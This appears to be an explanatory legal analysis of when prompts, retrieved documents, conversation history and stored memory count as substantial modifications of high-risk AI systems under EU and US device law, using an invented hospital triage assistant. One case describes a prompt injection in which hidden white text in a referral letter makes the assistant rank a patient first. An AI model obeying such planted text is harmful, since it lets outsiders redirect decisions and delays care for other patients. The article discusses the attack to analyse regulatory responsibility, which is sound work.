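# When in-context manipulation counts as modifying a regulated AI system

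## How an AI system's behaviour can change while its code and weights stay the same

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Training sets the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it continues a given text. Companies build products on these models, such as software that answers customers, screens job applications or helps a nurse decide which patient a doctor should see first. Such a product can start to behave differently after it is sold, even if its code and the model's weights stay the same, because the text going into the model has changed.

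A model's context is everything it reads when it produces an output, including standing instructions from the product's maker, the user's question, any documents the software has looked up, the conversation so far and notes from earlier sessions. An in-context change is a shift in behaviour that comes from the context alone. Many of these changes are accidental, but deliberately causing one is in-context manipulation.

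Some products must pass an official assessment before anyone may sell them. An in-context change can make it unclear whether such a product is still the one that passed, and therefore whether somebody has to assess it again. For example, software that a hospital bought in spring might rank patients differently in autumn, even though its code and weights are the same.

### Assessment before sale

Regulators examine some products before sale because, by the time complaints or accident figures reveal a fault, it has already hurt people. Patients, for example, cannot test the software that ranks them. AI adds another difficulty, which the European Commission describes in *AI Act*, its overview of the law of that name. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it is hard to judge afterwards whether the system put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

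The method assumes that the product in use is the same as the one somebody tested. This is roughly true of a ventilator, apart from wear. The assumption is harder to maintain for software because makers issue updates, but they write new code for each update, give it a version number, and can consider before releasing it whether it needs a new review. An in-context change may come with no release or version number, and weeks may pass before anybody notices it.

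The main European law here is the AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. It applies in part already and will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Four of its terms come up whenever lawyers discuss changed systems. The definitions are in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page with the text of that article:

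- A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.
- The intended purpose is the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider sets them out in the instructions, the sales materials and the technical documentation. ("Context" has its everyday meaning in this definition: the circumstances of use, and not the text that a model reads.)
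- A conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk uses are those that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights.

An AI system that has passed its assessment may need a new one after a substantial modification. This is, roughly, a later, unforeseen change that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

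Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) interprets those words to cover in-context learning, where a model picks up a task or pattern from the text it is given, and the accumulation of memory, though the definition mentions neither. The paper also describes legal scholarship on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. Scholars in this field argue that the Act presupposes discrete technical artefacts with static risk profiles and fixed roles for the companies involved, and that adaptive systems strain those assumptions.

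### A triage assistant

Suppose a hospital emergency department uses an AI assistant for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The vendor, a software company, built the assistant on another firm's language model and froze the model at one version, so its weights never change. A nurse types in what she knows about each waiting patient. The assistant looks up the hospital's triage protocols, ranks the patients and gives reasons, and the nurse decides whether to follow the ranking.

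Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The vendor's documentation states the intended purpose as ranking adult emergency patients for review by a triage nurse, in line with the hospital's protocols. The firm that trained the model may also have legal duties, but those apply to the model. Nannini and colleagues point out that when a system runs on someone else's general-purpose model, there are two objects to regulate and often two companies to hold responsible.

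The assistant is invented, but hospitals have tried similar tools. *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) compared three kinds of AI model on seven months of adult triage data from the Roger Salengro Hospital in Lille. The one based on a large language model scored best on a composite measure, ahead of the nurses' own triage. The comparison was retrospective, so it does not show how the tool would perform on a crowded evening with nurses reacting to it.

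Such an assistant would count as high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, and the examples in its *Essential Services* include a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department, even one that performs no clinical assessment. If the assistant also gives clinical guidance on individual patients, it is probably a medical device too. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) that the vendor would then have to comply with both medical device law and the AI Act at the same time. The Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027 for the uses it lists by name, including triage, and in August 2028 for products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices.

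### From context to output

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, a study of emergency triage, write the whole operation in one line:

f(X; θ) → Y

Let θ be the weights, X the input text and Y the output urgency level. An in-context change is a change in X that alters Y while θ stays constant.

When the nurse presses return, ordinary software in the assistant collects the vendor's instructions, the conversation so far, the protocols that seem relevant, any stored notes and the nurse's new question. It joins these into a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments, and sends the sequence to the model. The model uses its weights to calculate how probable each possible next token is, selects one and adds it to the sequence. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete, without changing its weights.

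The process starts again from nothing with the next question. In AI coding assistants, the application reassembles the full context on every call, and the service running the model keeps no state between calls (Mason, 2026, *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*). Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the same arrangement as standard, with the application sending the entire conversation every time. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation in a thread that expires five minutes after its last request. The application then doesn't have to resend the text, but the option applies only to the conversation.

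An in-context change alters text outside the model, which may be in a configuration file, a database of protocols or the record of a session. An inspector who compared the weights before and after would find them identical. The conversation given to the model does not have to be a true record. Anthropic tells developers that they can insert replies Claude never gave, and the model will continue from those as it would from its own.

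A model's output can vary even when its context stays the same. In *ALLMTS*, a study of telephone triage, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same 50 written cases ten times with identical instructions. In a fifth of the cases, the urgency level differed on at least one run. Two different rankings of the same patients are therefore, on their own, weak evidence that something in the context caused the difference.

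### Five channels

Developers once treated the context as a single fixed string, the prompt. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) divides it into components, including system instructions and information from earlier interactions. This division is also useful for legal purposes, because the components have different authors and some affect far more users than others.

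User input has the shortest effect. The nurse controls it, and it affects the patients she is asking about. Its direct effect ends with the answer, although her words stay in the conversation and may influence later answers.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software places before every user's input. The vendor writes the triage assistant's system prompt, though some products let the deployer write part of it. The prompt applies to every request, in every hospital that has the product, until somebody edits it. Such edits are routine. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* advises developers to start with a minimal prompt, test it, and add instructions and examples as failures appear. On recent Claude models, a developer can also add a system instruction partway through a conversation, and it has the same authority as the original prompt.

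Retrieval can change a system's behaviour a great deal by adding documents to its context. The telephone triage system of Janiszewski and colleagues draws on 314 clinical guidelines, too many to fit into the context at once. The software converts the case and each guideline into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then shortlists the guidelines whose numbers are closest to those of the case. The model chooses one from that shortlist. When given only a list of permitted answers with their definitions, the model recommended the right level of care in 47% of 566 written cases. This rose to 50% with a general web search and to 90% with the text of the selected guideline. The guidelines' publisher had written the cases to test those same guidelines, which inflates the 90% figure, and the selected guideline also narrowed the choice of answers.

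The hospital decides which protocols are in the triage assistant's retrieval store, and the vendor's search code determines which of them reach the model. Until someone replaces it, a protocol influences the assistant's output in every patient case where it is retrieved.

Conversation history builds up as the nurse and the assistant exchange messages. It lasts until the session ends and affects the patients who come up in it. Length alone can make the model recall information less accurately, a decline Anthropic describes as "context rot". When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software may replace it with a summary, often written by the model itself. Any detail the summary leaves out is lost for the rest of the session unless someone supplies it again.

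Persistent memory carries information between sessions: the assistant writes notes to a file or database, and the software later puts them back into the context. In an example from Anthropic, Claude kept tallies over thousands of steps of a Pokémon game, then read its notes after a context reset and carried on. In a hospital, nobody writes such notes directly. The assistant generates them from many people's work under the vendor's rules, and they last until someone deletes them. Depending on the design, notes may be tied to one nurse's account and affect her patients, or be shared across a department and affect every patient treated there.

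People outside both companies can also get text into the context. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists untrusted content from users and from the tools that an AI agent calls among the components of context. A letter, web page or form may contain instructions that its recipient never meant the model to follow, and the model receives them in the same sequence of tokens as the vendor's instructions.

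In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) proposed a boundary between what belongs to an AI model or system and what doesn't, after screening 896 academic records and reviewing more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They define a model as its trained parameters and its architecture, which specifies how to use them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the user's prompt is part of neither because it is data passing through. A document store is a component of the system if the deployment integrates it. They allow in their discussion that a system prompt stored in the deployment configuration can be a core component of the system, but their summary table lists the system prompt as not being a component.

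This inconsistency matters because a conformity assessment under the AI Act covers the system. Under these definitions, other parts of a system can change while its model stays frozen. The Act also defines "input data" as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. A retrieved protocol fits that description, but it also comes from a store that Sun and colleagues would count as part of the system.

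### Six cases

At least six things can change how the triage assistant ranks patients without changing the vendor's code or the model's weights.

1. A nurse words a question differently. She usually asks the assistant to rank the waiting patients by urgency. Tonight she asks who can safely wait, and a man with chest pain drops from second place to fourth. The next nurse asks in the usual way and gets the usual order.

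2. A long conversation shifts the rankings. A nurse keeps one session open through a night shift that began with a run of mild flu cases. By four in the morning the assistant is placing feverish patients lower than it would in a fresh session. Srirag and colleagues offer related evidence from six models and conversations of about twenty turns, each about a single patient. Removing the first four turns, where the patient states the main complaint, changed how well the models' labels matched the correct ones, at every later point in the conversation. Removing later turns made almost no difference. Their result concerns the pull of an opening, which is different from a slow slide over many patients.

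3. The hospital replaces a protocol in the document store. Its clinicians adopt new guidance on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a lower threshold for urgent treatment. A member of staff uploads the new file at noon. From then on patients with a fever and a fast pulse move up the list, as the clinicians wanted, and others move down.

4. The vendor rewrites the system prompt. After complaints that the assistant underrates serious cases, an engineer adds a sentence telling it to choose the more urgent level when in doubt. Every hospital that uses the product has the new instruction by morning.

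5. A referral letter contains planted text. Someone has added a line in white letters on a white background, invisible to the nurse, which instructs any AI system to put this patient first. The software extracts the text of the letter and passes it to the model along with everything else. The patient goes to the top, and because a ranking is relative, everyone he overtakes waits longer.

6. Stored memory gradually shifts the rankings. The assistant saves a short note whenever a nurse corrects it. On busy evenings nurses often move elderly patients with minor falls down the list, and the notes pile up. Three months later the assistant ranks such patients low by itself, on quiet mornings too. No single note accounts for the difference, and there is no date on which the behaviour changed.

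## What EU law means by a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification in one sentence, which doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents or memory. Whether an in-context change can qualify depends on how regulators and courts interpret the definition's fairly general terms, most of which the EU's legislators borrowed from older product law. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), that if a change does qualify, the law treats the modified system as a new one, which must undergo a new conformity assessment.

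Under the definition, a substantial modification is:

- a change to an AI system,
- after the provider has placed it on the market or put it into service,
- which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment,
- and which either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose covered by the assessment.

Timing is the easiest element to apply. Placing on the market is the first supply of a system for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service is the supply of a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use. All six changes to the triage assistant come later than that. Rewriting the system prompt during development was part of building the product, but rewriting it after the hospital has started work with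 the assistant may modify the system.

A change counts as foreseen only if the provider's assessment covered it. If a hospital plans to review its protocols every January, the new protocols are still unforeseen in the legal sense unless the provider's assessment covered such replacements. Article 43(4) also exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after sale.

### Whether context is part of the system

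The phrase "a change to an AI system" is the strongest textual reason to exclude context from the definition of substantial modification. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as something that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A system that receives input is presumably distinct from that input, so new input would not change the system. The Act's separate definition of input data supports this reading. Under it, neither the nurse's question about who can safely wait nor the referral letter with the planted text would be a change to the system.

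It fits the system prompt less well, since most people would say that an engineer who rewrites the vendor's standing instructions has changed the product. The document store is harder to classify. If the store is part of the system, replacing a protocol changes a component's contents, much as a new map changes a navigation device. But if the protocol is merely input data, replacing it leaves the system unchanged.

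The mention of adaptiveness in the definition of an AI system supports a wider reading. Under Recital 12, adaptiveness refers to self-learning capabilities that allow a system to change while in use, so a system can change in the Act's sense without an engineer altering it. If adaptiveness covers in-context learning and accumulated memory, as Nannini and colleagues argue, an assistant that reads three months of its own notes has changed in that sense.

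That argument has two weaknesses. First, "self-learning" more naturally describes a system that keeps training and so changes its weights. Second, the assistant could already adapt when it was sold, so adapting in use does not make it a different system.

Recital 128, which concerns substantial modification, can support either side. Its examples of a change that may affect compliance are a new operating system and a new software architecture. Engineers make such changes deliberately, and a long conversation on a night shift does not resemble them. But the recital also discusses systems that continue to learn, "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Changes to their algorithm and performance are not substantial modifications, provided the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them.

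That proviso would be pointless if a change that arises by itself during use could never be a substantial modification, so the recital is the best textual evidence that stored memory falls within the definition. If nurses keep correcting an assistant until it starts to rank elderly patients with minor falls low, the assistant comes close to automatically adapting how it carries out its function. The argument is much weaker for a single oddly worded question, which has no effect after the session ends. Recitals also have limited legal force. Courts use them to interpret an article but cannot use them to extend it beyond its wording.

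### Effects on compliance and purpose

A change to the system is a substantial modification only if it has one of the two effects in the definition. The first is an effect on the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Schnurr reads this to include changes to a system's behaviour or outputs that affect how well it meets the requirements. One of his examples is retraining that makes a system more accurate for some groups of people and less accurate for others.

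On that reading, behaviour matters a great deal. Suppose the vendor's new sentence, which tells the triage assistant to choose the more urgent level when in doubt, halves the number of serious cases it underrates and doubles the number of minor cases it overrates. The accuracy figures in the vendor's documentation are now wrong. The nurses may also stop trusting a list that marks half the waiting room as urgent, which weakens human oversight. The article requires only that the change affects compliance, so the edit could meet that requirement even if the vendor is right to regard it as an improvement.

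The text planted in the referral letter raises a different problem, because Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its outputs, including through inputs designed to make a model err. If one line of white text can send a patient to the top of the list, the assistant may have been non-compliant on the day the hospital bought it. The letter revealed an existing weakness, so a new assessment of a "modified" system would be a strange remedy when the vendor would need to fix the original one.

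The other possible effect is a change to the system's intended purpose. Since the provider's documents set that purpose, conversation and stored memory cannot change it. A deployer can still shift the purpose in practice. Schnurr gives the example of an invented retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then feeds in performance reviews and attendance records so that the system can evaluate existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr concludes that these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

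A new sepsis protocol stays within the triage assistant's stated purpose, which covers only adults, even though it reorders the list. If the hospital loaded paediatric protocols into the store and began to rank children, it would go beyond that purpose without changing the code, the weights or the system prompt.

Smaller extensions are harder to classify. In one variant of Schnurr's example, the retailer adds no data or features but uses the system for every job it advertises. The purpose is still recruitment, which the Act lists as a single high-risk use. Schnurr asks the Commission to explain how large such an extension must be before it counts as a substantial modification.

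### The older product rules

Recital 128 refers to an established notion of substantial modification in EU product law. The fullest general account of that notion is in the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's notice of 2022 on how to apply EU product rules. It has a test for physical products and a parallel one for software. A software change makes a product substantially modified when three conditions are all met:

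1. The update modifies the product's original intended functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased, because of the update.
3. Somebody makes the product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that.

Updates and repairs that cannot affect compliance count as maintenance. Schnurr's rule of thumb for the general test is that a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures.

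The *Blue Guide* treats altered performance as a possible sign of a modified product, which supports the argument that behaviour is what matters. But the change must result from a software update, and nobody issued one in the drifting night-shift conversation. The *Blue Guide* is also soft law, meaning it expresses the Commission's view but does not bind the courts.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, turns a similar test into binding law. Article 3(16) defines a substantial modification as a change made "by physical or digital means" after the machine has gone on sale, which the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and the danger must call for particular remedies, such as new guards or protective devices that require changes to the machine's safety control system. This threshold is higher than the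 AI Act's, which does not require that the risk rise or that anyone add protection. "Digital means" could easily cover an edited configuration file, but notes that pile up over three months are harder to describe as a means by which somebody modified a machine.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and its examples

The definition closest to Article 3(23) is in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027. That act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a product has gone on the market, that affects its compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which it was assessed. The definition does not mention foresight, but under Recital 39 a manufacturer asks whether a change alters the level of risk in a way that its risk assessment did not consider.

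The Cyber Resilience Act would probably not govern the triage assistant. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a commentary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the law excludes medical devices and generally excludes software that runs remotely and that users merely access. Schnurr still recommends the law as a model. He thinks its thresholds, which concern only cybersecurity, do not transfer, but its method of separating routine software changes from substantial ones does.

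The European Commission published its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on 27 July 2026. The guidance is non-binding and contains 67 practical examples, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Under the guidance, whether a modification is substantial depends on what the change does. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, notes that neither the version number nor the amount of altered code settles the question. For example, a login that persists between sessions is a small convenience, but it can expose new data to theft.

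The Commission amended one paragraph on security updates before it adopted the final text. Addleshaw Goddard reports that such an update may be a substantial modification if it introduces new or increased risks not foreseen in the original assessment. This could happen if the update materially alters data flows or adds an interface that outsiders can reach.

The Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026 set out a series of invented cases, several of which involve configuration, remote services or changed behaviour:

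- A manufacturer tightens firewall rules, disables unused network ports and makes an existing extra login step compulsory. This is not a substantial modification, although customers may have to use the product differently.
- A factory monitoring system goes on sale with its automated controls switched off. The manufacturer had already assessed the risks of switching them on, so doing so later is not a substantial modification.
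- A program that encrypts files on the user's own computer starts sending them to the manufacturer's servers for encryption. This is a substantial modification, even though the manufacturer did it to fix a security flaw.
- An application that helps people organise their emails and documents begins to profile them and decide by itself which content to promote or suppress. This is a substantial modification because a tool under the user's control has become an automated decision-making system.
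- A manufacturer repairs a server with a faster memory module, and the server's core functions then run in a significantly different way that the risk assessment had not considered. This is a substantial modification. If the server is merely faster and stays within its assessed use, it is not.

The server example supports the view that changed behaviour should count, because whether the same kind of repair is a substantial modification depends on how the server then behaves. The monitoring system example supports relying on the original assessment, because a considerable new capability is acceptable if the manufacturer has assessed it beforehand. But in every example of a modification in the draft, somebody repairs the product, replaces a part or releases new software. No example involves a product whose software stays the same while the material it reads changes.

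Recital 39 of the law that the European Union (2024) adopted gives a closer example. A new feature may be a substantial modification if it adds a new input element to an application and requires the manufacturer to make sure that the application checks the input. Applied to triage, this example distinguishes opening a channel from using it. If the vendor lets the assistant read referral letters for the first time, it gives outsiders a new way to put text into the context. The draft's list of risk factors includes new interfaces, dependence on external services and greater exposure to people the manufacturer has no reason to trust, and all of these could apply. A malicious letter that arrives a month later uses the existing channel.

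After a substantial modification, manufacturers need not repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's account of the final guidance. The *Blue Guide* has the same rule. This rule is easier to follow for a replaced encryption module than for a sentence in a system prompt, because the model reads that sentence before every answer and it might affect any of them.

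### Schnurr's layers of change

Schnurr's paper deals more directly with context than any of these rules. It appeared in June 2026 in a series from the think tank CERRE. Several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave the series support or input, and corporate members discuss drafts behind closed doors with national regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups. The paper states that the views are the author's own and that the members are not responsible for them. Companies that sell or use AI have an interest in keeping the threshold for reassessment high. Schnurr's recommendation that routine changes should normally stay outside the regime fits that interest, but his broad list of changes that might matter does not obviously serve it.

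He proposes that the Commission's guidance should distinguish the layers at which a system can change:

- **The model:** fine-tuning on different data, training on new human feedback, or a different architecture.
- **The system around the model:** external tools, additional data sources, the software that lets a model act as an agent, and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities.
- **The safeguards:** filters on inputs and outputs, guardrails and safety thresholds.
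- **The organisation:** who oversees the system, who monitors it after sale, and how control passes between provider and deployer.

A change at one of these layers may alter the system's risk profile, but whether it is a substantial modification still depends on Article 3(23). Under the typology, a change can matter even without new code or new weights, as when a system prompt is revised.

Its wording leaves room for dispute. The vendor's instruction to choose the more urgent level makes the assistant do the same task with a different bias, without giving it a new capability. Schnurr's separate criteria for effects on compliance would probably cover the instruction if it changed accuracy significantly. Replacing one protocol in an existing store also differs from adding a data source, although a single protocol could affect more patients than a whole new library that the software rarely searches.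 None of the layers includes a user's questions or the conversation history.

Schnurr also describes a case that resembles a deployer's use of a system prompt. The retailer's HR department uses the vendor's configuration interface to change how much each criterion counts in its recruitment system and to lower the score a candidate needs to be shortlisted. Schnurr observes that the system's risk profile may shift even though no code or training data has changed.

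He does not decide whether this is a substantial modification, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. The vendor built the interface, so it must have expected customers to use it. But it may not have tested the extreme settings, even if it expected customers to move the slider. If it tested the recruitment system with a moderate emphasis on unbroken employment, and the retailer raises that emphasis to the maximum, people who took time off to care for children may drop off the shortlist. The problem is worse when a product lets a hospital write part of the system prompt, because the hospital can type anything rather than choosing from a slider's limited number of positions.

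In another of his examples, only a system's input changes. A hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates how risky an operation will be for each patient. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The risk estimator's vendor releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system now receives risk estimates with a different distribution from the ones used to validate it, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

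If a substantial modification requires a change inside the ward system, neither vendor has made one, but patients may still be less safe. Schnurr leaves open where the modification lies and who should be responsible for it. The case seriously challenges the view that input can never matter. But it doesn't show that the input modified the ward system, because the Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and monitoring might reveal the problem without a new conformity assessment.

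Gradual change is difficult for a similar reason. Schnurr suggests that the authorities might periodically check whether a series of small updates, none substantial alone, add up to a substantial modification, though he warns that this would add to the cost of compliance. His proposal concerns updates, but the notes in the triage assistant's memory would need the same periodic check for the law to cover them at all, because no single note is significant enough to assess.

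### Missing guidance and later dates

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to produce guidelines on how the rules on substantial modification work in practice. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on the resulting duties will follow. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the Commission has released a draft of them since then. According to Orrick, the Commission has also indicated that it may publish guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together.

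The 2026 amendment gives companies more time to prepare than the original Act did. The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classifies by their use, such as the triage assistant, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product safety law (Barnes & Thornburg, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

The meaning of modification also matters for older systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have their own fixed deadline. According to Recital 177, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Suppose a private hospital buys the triage assistant in spring 2027 and the vendor rewrites its system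 prompt in spring 2028. The high-risk requirements apply to the assistant for the first time if the new prompt is a substantial modification. Otherwise, the assistant can stay outside them even as its rankings continue to change.

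## How medical device law decides when software has changed

Medical device regulators were dealing with changed products long before the AI Act. In 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its first guidance on when a device maker must return for another review after a change, and in 2017 it added separate guidance for software. If the triage assistant counts as a medical device, rules of this kind apply to it in both the US and the EU.

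Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). To get FDA clearance, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices. It evaluates each device at a single point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. By June 2026, it did not appear to have authorised any device that runs on generative AI, the technology behind the triage assistant, so how it would treat an in-context change has to be inferred from rules for other software.

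The assistant might also fall outside the FDA's authority. American law excludes some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The vendor could point out that the assistant gives reasons for every ranking, but the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced the ranking. The discussion below therefore assumes that the assistant is a device and that the FDA has cleared it.

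### When a cleared device needs a new submission

The rule is in the federal regulations at 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3). A maker must submit a new 510(k) when a device it sells is "about to be significantly changed or modified" in either of two ways:

- The change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.
- The change is a major change in the device's intended use.

The word "could" means that the maker must consider a change's possible effects before releasing it. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), if the maker's risk assessment concludes that a significant effect is possible, the maker must submit a new 510(k), even if the changed software then passes all its routine tests. Beneficial effects count too, so a change intended to improve clinical outcomes significantly, or to reduce a known risk, probably requires a new 510(k) for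 that reason alone.

The maker compares the changed device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, which may be several updates older than the version on sale. It assesses each change separately and then all of them together. A series of small edits can therefore require a new submission even if no single edit would.

The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't cover the highest-risk devices, which need a fuller kind of approval. It takes the maker through four questions:

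1. Does the change serve only to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or the device? If so, the maker probably needs only to document it.
2. Does the change only return the device to the specification of the most recently cleared version? If so, the maker again probably needs only to document it.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does it require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
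4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications that relate directly to the intended use? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).

Two hypothetical examples in the guidance show how much depends on the specification. A surgical robot has sensors that stop an instrument when their position readings differ by more than a set threshold. In the first example, the maker wants fewer false alarms and increases the distance the instrument's tip may travel before it stops. The maker's own analysis finds the wider limit safe, but the change still needs a new 510(k) because it alters a safeguard and the robot no longer meets the cleared specification. In the second example, the maker also adjusts threshold settings, but does so by improving the calculation so that the sensors ignore harmless fluctuations, and the tip stays within the original limit. That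 change does not trigger a new 510(k) under the third question, because the robot still does what the FDA cleared it to do.

### The vendor's new instruction

The FDA defines software as "electronic instructions used to control the actions or output of a medical device", among other functions. A system prompt closely fits this definition, although the officials who wrote it in 2017 were presumably thinking of programs. The agency also treats every software modification as a design change, whether the maker calls it a patch, a bug fix or a tweak. The vendor would therefore struggle to argue that its new sentence, which tells the triage assistant to choose the more urgent level when in doubt, is not a software change.

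The new sentence has nothing to do with cybersecurity, so the vendor moves to the second question. Suppose the cleared specification allows the assistant to underrate up to 5% of serious cases, and hospitals' complaints reveal a rate of 8%. If the new sentence brings the rate back to 5%, the vendor could say that it has only returned the assistant to its specification. But the assistant will now also rate more minor cases as urgent. If the specification limits those errors too, the edit may push the assistant over that limit.

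Under the third question, the vendor has to consider the patients who drop down the list. A patient who cannot wait can be overlooked in a longer list of supposedly urgent cases, which is a risk of serious harm. The nurse's review becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of urgent labels grows, though the vendor might argue that it already controls this risk.

The fourth question is the hardest for the vendor. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker needs a new 510(k) for an improved algorithm that detects life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. The improvement changes the algorithm's sensitivity, the share of dangerous rhythms it catches, and its specificity, the share of harmless ones it correctly ignores. An instruction to choose the more urgent level also trades one against the other. The vendor wrote it in response to complaints about underrated serious cases, and that purpose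 also suggests that a submission is needed. On the FDA's approach, the vendor would probably need clearance before adding this one sentence, unless the FDA had already authorised such edits in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists later changes the maker may carry out without a new application.

Edits that look harmless are harder to judge. The FDA advises makers to consider how their software is structured, because a change to one module of a well-divided program is less likely to affect the others. A system prompt has no such divisions, so even an instruction to write shorter explanations might change the rankings, and only testing would show whether it had.

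### The hospital's new protocol

A sepsis protocol is not obviously software, even under the FDA's broad definition, because clinicians wrote its instructions for other clinicians. None of the 24 worked examples in the software guidance concerns the contents of a reference document. The nearest two involve a laboratory analyser that mixes up old and new records of its chemical supplies. In one, the maker adds columns to a table, which only restores the original specification. In the other, the maker creates a separate database and has to change the specification, so it must go on to the guidance's third question. Both examples concern how the analyser stores its records, and the FDA doesn't discuss changes to the records themselves that alter the analyser's results.

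If the vendor itself replaced the sepsis protocol, the answer to the fourth question would depend on how it had written the specification. Suppose the FDA cleared an assistant that ranks patients according to whatever protocols the hospital has loaded. A new protocol with a lower threshold for urgent treatment would then change many patients' places in the ranking, but the assistant would still perform as specified. If the specification instead requires a certain accuracy on a fixed set of cases scored under the old protocol, the new protocol could make the assistant miss that target.

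Vendors therefore have a reason to define performance as agreement with the current protocol. A careful reviewer would accept that definition only with evidence that the assistant can follow protocols that are new to it, and a test on one hospital's documents would not provide that evidence.

### Changes by someone other than the maker

The software guidance addresses makers, but here the hospital replaced the protocol. When anyone other than the maker changes a device, the relevant concept is remanufacturing. Under the FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024), a remanufacturer is any person who processes, restores or does "any other act" to a finished device that significantly changes its performance or safety specifications or its intended use. Remanufacturers have broadly the same duties as the original maker. They must register with the FDA, run a quality system, report injuries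 and obtain a new clearance where the device needs one.

Servicing, by contrast, means repairing or maintaining a device so that it meets the maker's original specifications. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024) explains that the FDA generally leaves independent companies alone if they only service devices, so a company has much to lose if its work counts as remanufacturing. The FDA decides based on the work itself, regardless of what the company calls it.

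The FDA provides a flowchart for deciding whether a change to a physical part is remanufacturing, but it tells companies not to use the flowchart for software, because many software changes are likely to be remanufacturing and traditional statistics cannot establish the probability of a software failure. It instead lists software activities that are probably not remanufacturing. These include installing the maker's updates, reinstalling the original software, restoring an earlier configuration, backing up data, managing user accounts, and switching Wi-Fi on or off in line with the intended use. Other software changes are likely to be remanufacturing, and anyone who believes a particular change is an exception should document why.

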